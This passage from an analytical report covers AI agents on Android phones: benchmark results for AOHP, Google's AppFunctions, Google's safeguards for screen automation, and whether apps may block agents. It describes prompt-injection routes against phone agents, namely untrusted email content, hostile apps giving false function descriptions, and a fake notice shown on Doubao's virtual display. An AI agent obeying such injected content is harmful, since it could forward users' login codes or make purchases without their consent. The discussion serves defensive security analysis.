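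The researchers tested AOHP's usefulness more thoroughly, by running the open-source agent OpenClaw on 30 tasks in real apps. The average completion rate, which gives credit for partly finished tasks, was 75.6% on AOHP and 54.4% on standard Android. The agent fully completed 11 tasks on both systems. These took a total of 19 minutes on AOHP and 34 minutes on standard Android, and the agent used about half as many tokens on AOHP.

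This is a fairer comparison than Aura's because the agent was the same on both systems. But the researchers wrote the tasks themselves, and several require abilities that AOHP adds, such as catching a notification before it disappears. The gains come from the new ways of reaching apps and files, so they don't show how much the security features alone reduce performance.

### Functions that apps offer to agents

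Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* explains how apps can offer functions to agents on phones with Android 16 or later. A developer writes a function, such as one that creates a calendar event from a title and a start time, and describes it in ordinary language. Android keeps an index of the functions that installed apps offer. An agent with the necessary permission searches the index, picks a function and fills in the details. The app then runs the function on the phone and returns the result.

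Policies like Progent's would be easier to apply to AppFunctions than to taps. The app also receives the request through a separate channel, so it doesn't have to guess whether a person is touching the screen.

An agent that calls functions can still encounter untrusted content. In one of Google's examples, the agent has to read Lisa's email to find a noodle recipe and add the ingredients to a shopping list. Function descriptions can also carry untrusted content, because app developers write them. The agent's model reads these descriptions to decide which function to call, and a hostile app could describe a function as something it isn't.

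AppFunctions are still only partly available. *The Intelligent OS* (McCullough, 2026) introduced them in February, when Gemini could already search Samsung's photo gallery on the Galaxy S26 and handle some calendar, note and to-do tasks on several makers' phones. In May, Google was testing message sending and voice calls with KakaoTalk, a Korean messaging app, in a private preview.

Any developer can write functions and test them locally, but Google limits which apps and assistants can use the whole system. On October 28, Google announced a common platform for connecting apps to Gemini and Google Search (Li, 2026, *Google adding more Connected Apps to Gemini and Search*). Developers who want to publish functions for Gemini now apply to that platform's preview, according to Google's updated overview. Apple's App Intents framework similarly lets iPhone developers declare actions that Siri can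 run.

### Google's safeguards for screen automation

For apps that offer no functions, Gemini can operate the screen through Android's Computer Control framework. The app's developer doesn't have to write any code for this, according to Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system*.

Siddiqui found that Google's list of apps permitted to use the framework pairs each package name with the app's signing certificate, so a forged app with the right package name doesn't qualify. The commercial agents in AgentScan lacked this protection. Google's rules for phone makers also provide for a list of forbidden apps and require phones to follow the latest version of both lists. Because Google sends the list of permitted apps from its servers, it can presumably remove a compromised app from it without waiting for a system update.

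In May 2026, Google's *Android’s Agentic Future* set out further safeguards. Some were already in place and others were promises.

| Safeguard | Status |
|---|---|
| Gemini starts a task only on request and works only in apps the user allows | In place in May |
| Gemini asks for confirmation before a purchase | In place in May |
| The user can watch the agent work, and a notification stays visible while it runs | In place in May |
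| The user can turn automation on for individual apps in the settings | Promised for later in 2026 |
| The phone shows which assistants used which apps in the last 24 hours | Promised "soon"; not available on August 31 |
| Android has new defences against prompt injection | In development in May |

Google announced the activity history without a release date, according to Android Authority's *Android will soon show what AI assistants are doing on your phone*. On August 31, Android Authority found a new settings page for agents in a test version of Android, but the page didn't list any agents yet. Google had also promised a status indicator for agents working in the background, like the existing ones for the camera and microphone.

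In February, McCullough wrote that Gemini was designed to alert users before "sensitive tasks", such as purchases. The safeguard Google promised in May covers only purchases, but it requires the user's approval instead of just an alert. Neither promise clearly covers forwarding a login code. Google's wording, that Gemini "is designed to require" confirmation, also leaves unclear whether ordinary code enforces the rule or the model determines when it applies.

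A user watching the agent could spot an attack like Zou and colleagues' fake notice on Doubao, which appeared only on the virtual display. But the user would have to be looking at the right moment, and most people delegate a task so that they can do something else.

The promised activity history would help afterwards, but it covers only 24 hours, so someone who notices a strange message a week later would find nothing. It would also show only which apps the assistant used, not what it read or did there. Aura's log would contain much of that missing detail, and the user could export a signed summary for a dispute. The drawback is that the log is also a detailed record of the user's life, so Aura lets the user delete it.

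### Whether an app can refuse an agent

WeChat and several Chinese banking apps blocked ByteDance's Doubao assistant in December 2025, even though the phone's owners had chosen to use it. ByteDance then cut back the assistant's functions, and Zou and colleagues describe its shorter list of compatible apps as a retreat into a "walled garden".

The agent makers' best argument is that people may delegate anything they could do themselves. Someone who can read their own messages and order their own food can ask another person to do it for them, and the restaurant doesn't get to decide who taps the screen.

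App makers have both security and commercial reasons to object. A bank that can't distinguish an agent from malware has good grounds to block both, especially if it may have to deal with the resulting fraud. But Zou and colleagues note that agents also threaten apps' income, because an agent that goes straight to the order button skips advertisements and recommendations. Outsiders can't easily tell which reason matters more. Tencent, which owns WeChat, develops its own agents, so it has a commercial interest in which assistants can use WeChat.

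Users mostly lose when the two sides fight, because they paid for an assistant that can't open the apps they use most. A user's consent also doesn't cover the other people in a WeChat conversation, who haven't agreed to let an assistant read their messages or send them to a cloud model.

One solution is to require permission from both the user and the app. An app that agrees can offer narrow functions, ask for a fingerprint before payments and record which actions the agent took. The consumer version of Doubao takes a step toward this by letting apps declare limits on automation.

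The drawback is that every app gets a veto, which a dominant app could use to shut out all assistants except its own. A veto is well justified when an agent moves money or sends messages, because a mistake can harm the bank or other people, but much less so when the agent only looks up the user's past orders. Apps could reasonably be allowed to require a person's approval for risky actions but not to block harmless ones.

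On Android, Google largely controls the second permission through its lists of assistants and apps. In India, Siddiqui found that Gemini could use the delivery apps Zomato and Blinkit but not their rivals Swiggy and Zepto, which weren't on the list. Whatever the reason, Gemini can't place orders through the missing apps' screens. Google also makes Gemini, one of the assistants competing for a place on its list. Vetting agents centrally keeps hostile ones out, but it would be easier to trust if the company in charge published its criteria and let others appeal its decisions.

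Google wants its privacy and security practices to become industry standards for all assistants on Android. Aura's registry would have even more power, because it could shut an agent out of every phone that uses the registry by revoking the agent's identity card. Zou and colleagues suggest that operating-system makers, device makers and other interested parties run the registry, either centrally or as a federation. They acknowledge that companies would first have to agree on common formats for identity cards and permissions, and on which actions count as sensitive.
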